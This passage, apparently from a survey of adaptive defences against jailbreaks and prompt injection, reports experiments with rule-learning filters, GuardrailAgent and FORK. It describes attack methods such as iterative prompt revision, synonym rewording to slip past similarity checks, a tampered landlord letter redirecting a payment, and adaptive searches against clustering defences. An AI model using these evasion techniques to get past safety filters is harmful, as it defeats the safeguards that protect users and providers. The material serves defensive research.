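The fixed filter did almost nothing to stop the first attacker, but on the same benchmark it cut the success rate of undisguised harmful requests from 25.9% to 2.8%. Two other models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, were already harder to break and gained less from the rules.

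Most of the benefit came from keeping a record of past failures. When the model had access to only that record, the first attacker's success rate fell from 98.0% to 42.3%. Turning the failures into rules reduced it to 28.1%, and organising the rules under more general ones reduced it to 17.8%. Generated variants had likewise helped the filter in *Rapid Response* generalise.

Continuing to learn helped too, but less than the early rules did. In a test on GLM-5.2, the second attacker succeeded 23.4% of the time without a defence, 13.4% when the system stopped writing rules after the first 100 harmful requests, and 9.4% when it kept writing them. The early rules accounted for about 10 of the 14 percentage points of reduction.

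The rules also increased the number of rounds of revision that successful attacks needed. In a run of 100 harmful requests against DeepSeek V4 Flash, the first attacker succeeded with 98 when there was no defence, after a median of three rounds. Against the rules, it succeeded with 10, after a median of 11.5 rounds. Some of those 10 successes came early, while the system had few rules or none.

The judge is a weak point because it classified some legitimate tasks as harmful when one of their steps would be harmful in another context. The system then wrote rules that obstructed similar tasks. On harmless tasks, the model scored 66.9% without rules, 64.7% with a fixed set of rules and 63.1% when the system kept learning. Piet and colleagues saw a related problem in their weekly retraining, where a filter with poor labels was retrained on its own mistakes. Le and colleagues also expect the rules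 to work less well on attacks that differ a lot from earlier failures. The two attackers adapted to refusals, but they were general tools not designed to exploit this kind of defence.

### Updates on a schedule

The filters from Sangfor and from Le and colleagues update after a failure. *GuardrailAgent* can also update on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly. It searches for new collections of jailbreak prompts and new research papers, stores the prompts, and summarises the techniques described in the papers. It can therefore learn of a technique before anyone has used it against the provider. To check a new prompt, it first looks for similar stored prompts and then compares the prompt with the summaries.

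The system also learns from its own misses by storing any jailbreak prompt that the prompt check misses but the answer check catches. When the system started with nothing stored, this feedback alone raised the share of jailbreaks the prompt check caught from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 harmful prompts. Fixed personas were among the easiest to learn, because every copy has nearly the same meaning. Prompts that an automated attacker had revised many times varied more, and the system learned them less well.

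The feedback depends on the second check catching what the first one missed, and it often doesn't. In a test of prompts that had produced harmful answers, the fully prepared system missed 13.7% at the first check and caught only 15.9% of those at the second, so it could not learn from the rest.

The team also replaced words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts with synonyms, up to 20 times per prompt, to try to make them different enough from the stored ones to get past the first comparison. This worked for 232 prompts, but the comparison with summaries caught all but 48 of them. Only 20 then produced a harmful answer, or 1.4% of the total, compared with 4.9% for the original prompts. Rewording a prompt to get past a filter can evidently ruin it as a jailbreak, and Dalvi and colleagues built the same constraint into their game with spammers. However, the rewording targeted only the first comparison,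 so an attacker who targeted both might do better.

*GuardrailAgent* wrongly blocked 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, some of which involved role-play. One blocked prompt asked the model to act as a travel guide and plan a day in Rome. The system had matched it to a stored "jailbreak" that was itself a request for a travel itinerary. The stored prompt came from a collection Shen and colleagues gathered in 2023, relying mainly on users' tags. A harmless request for a coding exercise was similarly matched to a stored prompt for a coding tutor. An automatic update can therefore import other people's labelling mistakes, which here again led the filter to mistake harmless role-play for a jailbreak.

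The system would also be hard to use with a busy chatbot, because checking a prompt takes 6.8 seconds on average and checking the answer takes another 3.6. The chat models in the tests were old and weakly protected, which makes the filter's contribution easier to measure but gives little indication of how much it would add to a current model.

### What a block gives away

The notices Fable 5 showed when it blocked a request helped both honest users and attackers. In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) tried to help only the honest users, with a filter that checks an agent's actions before the agent carries them out.

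Suppose a user asks an agent to update a rent payment based on a letter from the landlord, but an attacker has changed the letter to send the money to the wrong account. A filter that blocks the payment without explanation stops the theft, but the agent may give up on the legitimate change too. If the filter's message lists the evidence that would make the new account acceptable, the attacker can forge that evidence. A better message states that the user's request covers the amount but not the recipient, which lets the agent make the right payment and gives the attacker no useful information.

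The team trained the filter's written guidance against an attacker that reads every message. The two sides took turns to improve, for four rounds each, on 65 pairs of harmful and legitimate tasks. Each side also kept facing earlier versions of the other, so that a fix for the latest attack wouldn't reopen an old weakness. If M(i, j) is the success rate of attacker version i against filter version j, the attacker chooses a mixture x of its versions and the filter a mixture y of its own to reach

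max over x, min over y, of Σ x(i) × M(i, j) × y(j)

Each side trains most against the opponents that currently give it the most trouble. The spam filters that Dalvi and colleagues simulated in 2004 lacked this protection.

The team then stopped updating the filter and let a different attacker adapt to it, with five tries at each task. Across three agents, attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 78.4% without a filter, and the agents still completed more than 85% of their legitimate tasks when nobody was attacking. In one comparison, attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time when the filter gave no explanation, 31.1% when it used the learned messages, and 39.3% when it followed explanation rules that people had written. The learned messages therefore gave the attacker almost no help.

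An attacker can tell that an attempt failed even when the filter blocks it silently, and that is enough information to run an automated search if the attacker can make thousands of attempts. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that filters stop existing searches of this kind when they group similar prompts from all users and judge them together, but that attackers can adapt to these filters.
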